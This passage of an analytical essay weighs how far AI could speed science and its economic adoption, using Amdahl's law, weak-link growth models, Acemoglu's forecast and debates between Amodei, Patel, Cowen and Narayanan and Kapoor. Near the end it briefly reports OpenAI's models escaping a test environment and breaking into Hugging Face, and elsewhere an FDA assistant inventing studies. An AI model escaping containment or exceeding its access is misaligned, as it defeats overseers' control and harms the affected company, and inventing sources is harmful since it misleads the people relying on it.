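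Computers can do part of the checking. In the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. The release groups its manuscripts into 372 families of results, so around 216 families lack one. If each took a specialist 100 hours to check, the total would be nearly 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work for one person. Mathematicians could divide the work, but only a few people understand each narrow field.

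Machine checking may remove much of that burden. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. But the proof checker Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. If the person or program that wrote the statement left out a condition, Lean will correctly certify an easier theorem than the one intended. People also have to decide whether a result is new, whether it matters, and how to use its ideas elsewhere.

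Software has equally few physical steps, and the small rise in releases from AI coding tools suggests that human approval sets the pace here too. But a company can withdraw a faulty update within hours, so it can release early and learn from users' complaints. Withdrawing a drug may not reverse the liver damage it has caused, which is why medicine does most of its checks before use. Software in aircraft controls and medical devices goes through similar checks before release because its errors can kill.

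## How much can slow steps hold back fast ones?

Software and mathematics have fewer slow stages between a discovery and its use than medicine does. If AI speeds up only some stages, the overall speedup depends on how long the others take. For a single discovery, it can be calculated with simple arithmetic that computer engineers worked out in the 1960s. For many discoveries at once, or for a whole economy, the speedup also depends on whether the slow stages can handle more work and how far fast stages can substitute for them.

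### Amdahl's law

To find how long a path takes after a speed-up, keep the time of the unchanged stages and divide the time of the others by how much faster they have become. Suppose AI makes 40 percent of a twelve-year path ten times faster. The unchanged stages still take 7.2 years, and the others shrink from 4.8 years to about half a year, so

new length = 7.2 + 4.8 ÷ 10 ≈ 7.7 years.

The whole path is about 1.6 times faster. If the accelerated stages took no time at all, it would still last 7.2 years. In general,

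overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (unchanged share + accelerated share ÷ its speed-up),

and this can never exceed 1 ÷ the unchanged share.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) to question how much faster computers could become by adding processors. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40 percent of the instructions in programs of the time had to run one after another. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it by two-thirds, so he put the maximum speed-up at five to seven times.

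Several writers have applied the law to science. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guessed that AI could address about 90 percent of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. He put the share for commercial aviation at about 30 percent, because the industry must still build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace expensive fleets. That would allow only a 1.4-fold speed-up. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, considered a biomedical project that spends 5 percent of its time on reading and forming hypotheses. Making those tasks 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent.

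Nobody has measured these shares carefully, and small differences in them change the limit a lot. An unchanged share of 10 percent limits the speedup to tenfold, while a share of 20 percent limits it to fivefold. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that the share depends largely on how easily a field can check its results, and that formal and theoretical subjects will therefore speed up first.

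The shares can also change. Duraisamy acknowledged that better intelligence might open ways around a physical bottleneck. Amodei hopes for one-year clinical trials, for example, though Teslo disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

### Fixed delays and capacity limits

Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people can also use extra processors to do more work in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents. If part of a task needs new human judgement, extra agents cannot finish that task much sooner, but they can complete many more routine tasks at once. Similarly, a twelve-year path that shrinks only to 7.7 years could still carry ten times as many discoveries if the slow stages have enough capacity.

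Suppose that for ten years AI produces ten normal years' worth of discoveries every year, and then, for simplicity, discovery stops. In one scenario, every discovery comes into use after a fixed delay of eight years. In the other, there is no fixed delay, but a capacity limit lets society bring only two normal years' worth of discoveries into use each year.

| Year | Years' worth discovered | In use with an eight-year delay | In use with a ceiling of two a year |
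|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 100 | 40 | 24 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the fixed delay, a century of progress still reaches users over a single decade, but eight years late, so all of it has arrived by year 18. With the capacity limit, the last discovery reaches users in year 50, so AI has doubled the normal pace at which discoveries reach users rather than multiplied it by ten.

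At year 10, the world with the delay and the world with the ceiling look alike. Each has 20 years' worth of discoveries in use, and the discoveries just coming into use were made in year 2, eight years earlier. Yearly records would distinguish the two, because nothing comes into use before year 8 in the world with the delay. But real delays vary, which can hide that difference too. Suppose a fifth of discoveries, such as new software, need no wait, and the rest need twelve years. Two years' worth then come into use in each of the first ten years, just as under the ceiling. By year 22, the whole century of progress is in use, compared with 44 years' worth under the ceiling.

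Early counts of new products therefore cannot show which kind of limit applies. The queue of unused discoveries is more informative. At year 10 it holds 80 years' worth in both worlds. In the world with delays, all of these discoveries are already in testing or some other necessary stage, while under the ceiling they are waiting for a place.

Many real waits are part fixed delay and part queue. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company also built its own animal-testing facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Cells and mice still respond at their own speed, so the company must have saved time mainly by removing the waits between steps. A delay that looks fixed in an ordinary laboratory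 may be mostly time spent in a queue.

When capacity is limited, the benefit also depends on which discoveries go first. If a few are far more valuable than the rest, 20 years' worth of well-chosen discoveries could bring much more than a fifth of the total benefit. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that as AI produces more candidates than laboratories can test, its ranking of those candidates will matter more. The reader proposed testing two or three lower-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones to see whether the ranking predicts success.

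### When one input is scarce

Inputs other than time can also be scarce. A rocket needs an engine as well as a thousand other parts, and improving those parts cannot make up for a missing engine. In what economists call weak-link models, output depends most on the scarcest or worst input.

How much slow steps hold back fast ones depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which they change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. At zero, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If the elasticity is below one, increasing one input while the other stays fixed can raise output only to a ceiling, but at one or above, it can raise output without limit.

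With an elasticity of one half and equal weights, output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs. To find it, divide one by each input, average the results, and divide one by that average:

output = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/AI + ½ × 1/other input).

The next table starts with one unit of each input and increases only AI.

| AI input | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity 1 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
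| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of substitution of one half, even unlimited AI only doubles output. Amdahl's law is the same calculation. A computer that splits its time equally between two jobs runs only twice as fast if one of them becomes instant.

Weak links in firms can produce weak links in the whole economy. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that each need their inputs in fixed proportions. Under further assumptions, the economy they form has an elasticity of substitution above zero but below one, so it can replace some human work with AI even if no single firm can.

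### How much could AI speed up research?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied a weak-link model to research itself. In his model a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, where "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and the elasticity is one half,

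multiple of the old rate of progress = (1 ÷ share of spending on tasks that stay slow)².

If machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, progress is 1.5² = 2.25 times as fast, because two thirds of the old spending is on tasks that stay slow. Removing the delay from the machine tasks multiplies progress by 1.5, and moving the money they used to cost to the slow tasks multiplies it by 1.5 again.

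The table shows the limits for different ranges of tasks. Jones gives all of them except the ninefold one, which follows from his formula.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Share of old spending on slow tasks | Limit on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines already do | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
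| Those and 25% of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Those and 50% of researchers' tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| Those and 90% of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

For progress to become ten times faster, as Amodei's forecast for biology requires, machines would therefore have to take over slightly more than half of researchers' current tasks, however intelligent the AI. If they took over 80 percent, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. This makes Amodei's assumption that powerful AI can direct laboratory equipment crucial. If it couldn't, AI might be confined to work on a computer, and Jones's model would rule out a tenfold gain in any field where most tasks are physical.

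Jones takes wages and prices as given, so his laboratory can always buy more of the slow tasks. If a slow task needs something in fixed supply, such as patients with a rare disease, money saved on other tasks cannot buy more of it, and the 2.25-fold gain falls to 1.5-fold. His multiples also describe only the first effect of better AI, and later gains would be smaller if ideas become harder to find.

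The elasticity of one half comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how researchers' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found weak links in all of them, with an elasticity of about one half in the median field. But they studied differences between people, so applying the result to machines requires an assumption they did not test.

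Jones also offers historical evidence. Inverting the largest matrices he uses in statistical work would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced thousands of times faster. In a 2026 talk (San Francisco Fed, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), he said that computing per dollar had grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in fifty years while total factor productivity had roughly tripled. Even the tripling is an overestimate, given how slowly productivity has grown since 1973. These examples are good evidence that excellent tools for a few tasks do not transform a field. They are weaker evidence about a technology that might take over most of a field's tasks, the case where Jones's own model allows enormous gains.

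Estimates for AI research are especially uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' labour. One measure of computing gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that more researchers could make up for scarce computers. Another measure, the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could run, gave an estimate of about zero, so additional researchers would achieve nothing without more computing. Both estimates came from the same companies' data, so there is little reason to trust any single figure.

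Weak links can also matter when progress in different fields combines to raise living standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress is an ordinary average across fields, which a few very fast fields can raise on their own. If half of all fields advance 19 times as fast as before and the other half keep their old pace, the ordinary average is ten, but the harmonic mean is only 1.9. If people need progress in every field, the first figure could be correct for the amount of new technology and the second for its effect on people's lives. Benjamin Jones makes this point about health, since curing one disease leaves patients vulnerable to the others.

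Even a small acceleration would matter over a long period. Jones notes that total factor productivity has grown about 1.8 percent a year over the long run. If it grew 1.44 times as fast, or about 2.6 percent a year, productivity after 150 years would be about 47 times its starting level instead of 14.

### Forecasts for the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a simpler formula in a 2024 forecast that others still argue about. He published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The formula multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by what they cost, by the average saving on those tasks:

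gain in productivity = share of tasks × average cost saving.

If AI makes 5 percent of tasks 15 percent cheaper, the gain is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75 percent. Amdahl's law gives almost the same answer when savings are small, in this case 1 ÷ 0.9925 − 1 ≈ 0.76 percent.

Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. He lowered this to under 0.55 percent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Tyler Cowen found a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, ten times Acemoglu's first figure. *contra acemoglu on ai* notes that many other academic economists also expect far larger effects than Acemoglu does.

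One objection is that AI can learn to do more tasks within the decade. If it affected 25 percent of tasks and saved 40 percent on each, the same formula would give 10 percent. By mid-2025, generative AI was already involved in 5.7 percent of American work hours, and a 15 percent saving on those hours would be nearly 0.9 percent, more than Acemoglu allowed for the whole decade. That calculation assumes workers use the saved time productively, and the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported a much smaller gain.

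Another objection is that the formula covers savings on existing tasks but not new products. The first cure for a disease is worth far more than a small reduction in the cost of treating it. However, productivity statistics also undercount new products, so this objection matters more for how much AI improves people's lives than for whether Acemoglu's forecast of measured productivity is accurate.

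The most important omission is faster research, because it raises the growth rate rather than adding a single gain. If AI raised annual growth in total factor productivity from 1 percent to 1.44 percent, as in the smallest of Jones's limits above, productivity after ten years would be about 4.4 percent higher than otherwise, six times the gain Acemoglu forecasts. But if discoveries took eight years to reach the economy, only two years of faster growth would fall within the decade, and the gain would be about 0.9 percent. So ignoring research is a large error over thirty years, but a fairly small one over ten if delays are long.

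Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) include the effect of AI on research in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They calibrated a weak-link model to American history and found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, but the tasks people still do hold the economy back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes their projections that output might be only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

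In the same model, faster automation leads to much higher growth. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which machines improve at every task as quickly as computer chips have, annual economic growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, predicts at least 30 percent by then, because its author expects automation to come even sooner than in that scenario. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Computers already invert matrices quickly, he writes, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. If AI can soon make most such decisions, his model no longer implies slow growth.

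## Could AI shorten its own diffusion?

People had to redesign factories around electric motors and rewrite company procedures for the computers of the 1980s, and much of the lag in adoption came from how long that work took. AI can write software, draft procedures and read a company's records, so it might do part of the work of adopting it. If it can do most of that work, the lags of electricity and computers are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

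### Is AI easier to take on than a person?

In his early 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that if AI could do the same work as people, employers should find AI easier to take on than a new employee. An AI system can read a company's messages and documents within minutes, while a person needs months to learn the same things. Employers can't be sure how good an applicant is, but they can test a model once and then run as many copies as they like, and the copies can share what they know. Employers go to the trouble of hiring people despite these difficulties, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages.

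Amodei replied that there are two fast exponentials: the capability of the models and, following from it, their spread through the economy. At a large company, a tool has to pass legal and security checks, and someone has to justify spending perhaps $50 million on it and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. An old program that checks the company's code may need rewriting, which the model can do, but someone has to tell it to.

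Amodei also said that many large companies had taken shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had moved much faster than when Anthropic sold them only basic access to its models. He has a commercial interest in this account, but it suggests that some of the friction shrinks when a product is good enough. He didn't think the friction would disappear. He guessed that even with powerful AI, revenue already in the hundreds of billions would grow threefold to fivefold a year, or perhaps tenfold. At threefold growth, $200 billion becomes $1 trillion in about 18 months, which is consistent with his lag of one or two years.

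Patel's best evidence came from his own work, where he had spent years trying to use language models for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rated them about seven out of ten at these tasks and still hired people, because people improve with feedback. Amodei answered that programming agents learn what they need by reading a company's code. Patel objected that code is an unusually complete written record, and that other jobs may not have one. Amodei also conceded that models had to become more reliable at operating a computer before they could do a job like video editing.

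Patel and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Patel's comparison is convincing for an AI that can fully replace an employee, and Amodei said that no such system existed yet. Current models do parts of jobs, so a company has to divide work differently to use them, which it rarely has to do when it hires a person. The comparison also doesn't show that AI could avoid delays that human workers face. A drug company would still need years of trials even if it hired a thousand excellent chemists.

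In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. This measure separates the effect of slow adoption from that of weak models. By Amodei's account, the gap had not yet begun in early 2026, so the light use of AI so far is weak evidence about how long it will last.

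### Limits outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that better AI will not remove most of the delay. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. New methods can appear quickly, but companies need longer to turn them into useful products, and adoption can happen only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change.

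Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none uses the type of model behind today's chatbots. Caution may not be the only reason, since simple methods often predict about as well as complex ones on this kind of data.

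Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting a diagnosis that somebody had already made.

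Safety also slows the learning that improves a system. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely expose the cars to much harder conditions at each step. Security incidents in 2026 led AI developers to pause or restrict their own systems, so growing capability can slow diffusion as well as speed it up.

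Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that many of the limits on diffusion lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. They also distinguished making a product available (deployment) from people using it (diffusion). Almost a year after ChatGPT users got access to "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent used them on any given day.

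In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that decides automatically when to use a thinking model. Use of thinking models rose dramatically, even though users had not changed their habits, because the software now made the choice for them. This is a small case of AI shortening its own diffusion, and it worked because nobody's permissions or job had to change.

The best-known opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself this way.

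The two groups nevertheless published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and cheaper. They also agree that if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They think that life in early 2029 will probably look much as it does now, and that AI might still be unfit for work that requires very high reliability.

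One of their shared predictions was that AI in early 2029 would not be able to discover new science independently. That already looks doubtful, because in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from a single model. However, OpenAI supplied the problems, so it is debatable whether the model worked independently.

The statement also shows that the two groups differ about diffusion mainly because they differ about how AI becomes capable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. If they are right, AI has to spread widely before it becomes good enough to speed up its own spread. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed think laboratories can build strong AGI before AI spreads widely, and gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

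### Cowen's human bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI models but expects their effects to be slow. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argued that human bottlenecks become more important as AI becomes more productive. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast the FDA approves them. Workers who hate AI, managers who are slow to adopt it and energy shortages can also slow AI's effects, even without regulation. He expected people who work with AI to become the weak link soon, so that most further improvement in the AI would be wasted.

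Cowen also relied on what economists call cost disease. It was his first answer when Patel asked him in an earlier interview why AI would not bring growth of 20 percent a year. Industries whose productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending, because everything else gets cheaper. Suppose half of a family's spending goes on things that AI can make ten times cheaper, and the other half on schooling and care that AI can't make cheaper. If the family keeps buying the same things, its total bill falls by 45 percent. The next tenfold improvement lowers the new bill by only 8 percent, because over nine tenths of it is now schooling and care. Cowen thinks much of the American economy already consists of slow industries that the government runs or subsidises.

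He guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and that the world would be very different after a few decades. The extra growth would make output about 16 percent higher after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, which is substantial but much less than a century of progress in ten years.

His argument assumes the human steps are fixed. It would be weaker if AI could do some of those steps or if people could find a way around them.

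### Can AI reorganise a firm?

AI companies are hiring people to help their customers reorganise. Albergotti (2025), in *The new hot job in AI*, reported that nobody yet sold powerful automation that worked out of the box, so start-ups placed "forward-deployed engineers" inside customers' companies to build systems around each one's needs. American job advertisements for these engineers rose from about 200 in 2024 to 1,200 in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the labour-market firm Lightcast in TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 800 between them in November 2026, most of them hired within the past year, according to an estimate in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*.

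If AI could already reorganise a firm, the companies that make it would hardly need these engineers. Some of the advertised jobs may be old consulting jobs with a new title, since three of the four largest advertisers are consultancies. The engineers also use AI, which may make them much faster. Amazon's cloud business aims to cut projects from "months to days", according to ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech’s latest gambit to drive AI adoption*, but that is a sales promise rather than a measured result.

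The number of engineers limits how many companies can get help setting up AI. If each engineer could help four companies a year, 800 engineers would reach 3,200. Anthropic plans to train 10,000 by the end of 2027, and at the same rate they would reach 40,000 companies a year. They could cover all of the roughly 20,000 American firms with 500 or more employees within six months. But about six million American firms have employees, and most will get help only if AI does the engineers' work or if software suppliers build AI into products those firms already use.

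Deployment experts quoted in TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* say the model is rarely the first thing to fail. They blame old software, permissions, compliance rules and unclear ownership of systems, though they sell help with deployment and so have a reason to blame the customer's organisation. AI can help with only some of these problems. It can rewrite old software, but it has no authority to decide who may see the payroll or which department loses its budget.

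AI also cannot take responsibility for mistakes. Fortune (2025) attributes many stalled projects to companies that leave individual employees to judge the output and deal with the errors. Suppose an insurer's AI saves $5 on each claim but makes a $100,000 mistake once in 50,000 claims. The mistakes cost $2 a claim on average, so the insurer still gains $3 a claim. The clerk who signs off the claims gains nothing and could lose her job over one mistake, so she checks every claim and the saving disappears. Her managers could fix this by accepting the loss on the company's behalf. The AI can't accept it, because it has no money and nobody can sue it.

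### New firms without old procedures

Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI may speed up its own improvement without speeding up its own adoption, because institutions change slowly. But new firms can also take customers from slow institutions and drive them out, a process economists call Schumpeterian displacement after Joseph Schumpeter, who described it. A company that starts today has no old procedures to replace, just as a manufacturer without a steam plant had less reason to build one.

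This route also takes time. If new firms that run mostly on AI start with 1 percent of an industry's sales, and their sales double every year relative to those of other firms, they will have about 39 percent after six years. If their sales grow by only 25 percent a year relative to those of other firms, they will have about 9 percent after ten.

The early evidence is mixed. AI has made it cheaper to create a product, but the recent rise in new apps has not led people to use new apps more. Anthropic is a useful test because it is a young company with few old habits to change, and it has its own models and strong reasons to use them. In early 2026, Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. That was still far from the tenfold speed-ups that claims of compressed progress require.

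New firms also need permission to operate in many industries. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Cruise, a self-driving car company, put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. Cruise lost its licence, which is a large part of why it fell behind. New firms are least likely to displace existing ones in the industries Cowen has in mind, since nobody can start a rival to a tax office, and a new hospital needs licensed doctors and contracts with insurers.

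### AI for regulators

If approval is the bottleneck, AI could help regulators. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help them read and summarise documents. CNN reported the following month that some employees had seen it invent studies, so they had to check its work. The agency's larger reforms mostly change what it asks of companies and when, rather than relying on AI.

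Reading applications faster would save little time for a single drug, because the review takes only about an eighth of the time between the first human trial and approval. AI could matter more if it let the same staff handle more applications. But companies can also use AI to write applications, which could offset the gain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this already happens in law and scientific research, where competitors use their productivity gains against each other and society benefits little.

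Even with an excellent AI reviewer, a person would still need to make the decision. The joint statement opposes letting current AI systems control government decision-making, though the *AI 2027* team might accept it once developers have rigorously shown that a system is safe. An approval is also a legal act that courts can review, and officials answer to elected politicians for it. Officials could approve nearly all of an AI's recommendations without reading them, but then their signatures wouldn't protect anyone. Legislators could change the law to let AI make some decisions, probably starting with those that are easy to reverse.

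### Predicting results instead of testing

AI would save the most time in medicine if it could predict a drug's effects in people, so that companies could skip some human trials. Regulators have started with animal tests, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some of those used for antibody drugs with computer models and lab-grown human cells. That could shorten a stage that usually takes about a year, but human trials take about nine years.

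Prediction can also make human trials smaller. If a model forecasts how each patient would fare without the drug, researchers can subtract the forecast from the result, and less unexplained variation remains. The number of patients they need falls according to

new number = old number × (1 − r²),

where *r* is the correlation between the forecasts and what happens, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The blood-pressure trial that needed 256 patients per group would need 192 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 49 with a correlation of 0.9. A smaller trial finds its patients sooner, though the treatment takes as long as before and rare harms are easier to miss.

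Replacing the treated patients as well is much harder, because the simulator would have to predict correctly how patients respond to a drug that nobody has taken. Epic's sepsis tool failed on patients after passing its tests on old records, and a simulator could fail in the same way. Researchers would have to check its predictions against real trials. If it were right about 30 new drugs in a row, its error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Several hundred correct predictions would be more convincing, but collecting them would take years unless researchers could test the simulator on past trials kept out of its training data.

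Narayanan and Kapoor add that society probably will not, and should not, let companies rapidly scale up experiments on people to train AI. Patients have to consent to a trial, and AI can't consent for them. American law also normally requires clinical studies to show that a drug works, so Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could routinely approve drugs based on simulations alone.

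## Is it inconsistent to depict fast science in a slow society?

If AI can do little to speed up its own adoption, ten years of very fast science could end with hospitals, offices and governments working much as they do now. Some writers seem to promise both a century of progress and a familiar world, which looks like a contradiction. Spelled out, the charge is an argument with three premises:

1. Compressed progress means that people are using its benefits within about ten years.
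2. People can use those benefits so soon only if hospitals, firms and governments change much faster than they do today.
3. In the future that the writer depicts, hospitals, firms and governments still change at today's pace.

Therefore, the depiction contradicts itself.

The argument is valid, so anyone defending the depiction has to reject a premise. The premise that institutions must change faster depends on evidence. The premises that a writer promised benefits within ten years and assumed that institutions stay slow depend on what that writer wrote, so the charge of inconsistency can apply to some writers and not others.

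### Who has made the charge?

Nobody seems to have published exactly this argument. The closest version concerns Sam Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman wrote that superintelligence was close, that robots might do useful physical work in 2027, and that it was hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. He also wrote that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* took the essay's title to suggest that the effects of superintelligence would be manageable and even mundane.

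Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, could not see how anyone could expect superintelligence by 2035 and also expect people to carry on much as usual with better tools. He asked whether Altman had an actual model of such a world. He objected because he thought AI would do every job better than people, including the new jobs Altman expected them to find, whereas the argument above is about slow hospitals delaying the benefits.

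Mowshowitz also pointed out that Altman had claimed little, because people loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE too. A statement that is true of almost any society can't conflict with fast science, which weakens the charge of contradiction. Altman also expected gradual changes to add up to something big over a few decades. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) described him as seeing the transformation begin while daily life still seems normal. That view is about the start of the process and leaves open what life will look like in 2035.

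Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in early 2025, made a milder criticism of Amodei. It found his account of faster discovery plausible but objected that he "only gestures at" the institutional changes it would require. For example, the FDA would have to decide how to approve a drug made for a single patient, which no ordinary trial can test. AI could suggest reforms, but people have been suggesting reforms to American health care for decades, and Arena Magazine thought the real obstacle was a lack of political will. Leaving out this step makes Amodei's account incomplete, but it can still be consistent.

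### What did Amodei promise?

A writer can avoid the inconsistency by claiming only that discovery will be fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse can do this because their claim doesn't depend on new medicines. Amodei summarised his forecast as the progress that biologists would otherwise have made, which might mean knowledge alone. But he also imagined today's children growing up to think of disease as we think of scurvy, and he expected Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, to become much easier to fund. Both outcomes require patients to have received the treatments, so he was predicting use as well as discovery.

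The evidence that Amodei assumed slow institutions is much weaker. It rests mainly on one sentence, in which he wrote that perhaps the world would not be "visibly different on the outside", although people would experience it as much better. That sentence ends a passage about curing mental illness, where the claim is quite plausible. The contraceptive pill changed many women's lives in the 1960s without changing how streets looked, and a cure for depression would similarly change how people feel each day.

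The remark is about appearances, and Amodei did not add that regulators and hospitals would keep working at today's speed. Elsewhere in the essay he hoped for reformed clinical trials and governments that take economic advice from AI. He also thought AI would eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system would no longer make sense. He did not depict a slow society, so he did not contradict himself. Arena Magazine's objection still stands, because he relied on institutions changing and wrote little about who would change them.

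### Must institutions change so quickly?

Other writers may well hope for both fast cures and unchanged institutions. These hopes conflict only if today's institutions could not deliver the cures in time, which depends partly on the kind of treatment. Existing clinics can give a vaccine that people need once. CAR-T therapy, which Amodei names as a model for future progress, is much more demanding. Doctors take immune cells out of a patient, a laboratory reprograms them to attack the cancer, and a hospital returns them. Amodei also expects treatments fitted to the genome of each person's tumour, which he says are possible today but require a great deal of expert time. AI might supply the expertise, but hospitals would still need laboratories, equipment and staff to treat millions of patients.

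The number of products matters too. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. Amodei suggested picturing a century of progress as ten advances like CRISPR and 50 like CAR-T. If each of these 60 advances led to one product, the regulator would have

60 ÷ 10 years = 6 extra products a year,

which it could probably manage without much reform. If each led to ten products, there would be 60 a year, more than everything the FDA approves now. The larger number seems more realistic, because advances like CRISPR and CAR-T are methods that companies can use against many diseases. Amodei's own warning in June 2026 that AI would overload drug regulators supports the same conclusion.

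Institutions can also speed up for one purpose while staying slow in general, as they did for the COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei wrote that regulators approved these in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Moderna's vaccine took roughly nine months to go from its first injection in a volunteer to American authorisation. Two months after that injection, phase 3 was still ten weeks away. To approve the vaccine then, regulators would have had to rely on antibody measurements from a few dozen people, or allow a faster kind of test, such as deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers.

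The vaccines are good evidence that an otherwise slow society can deliver one medical advance quickly, but not that it could deliver dozens at once. In 2020 governments concentrated money, staff and factories on one disease, and they could not have given the same resources to 50 diseases at the same time.

### Four forecasts

The next table applies the test to four of Amodei's forecasts. Its third column shows whether the slowest step is a fixed delay or a capacity limit (a ceiling).

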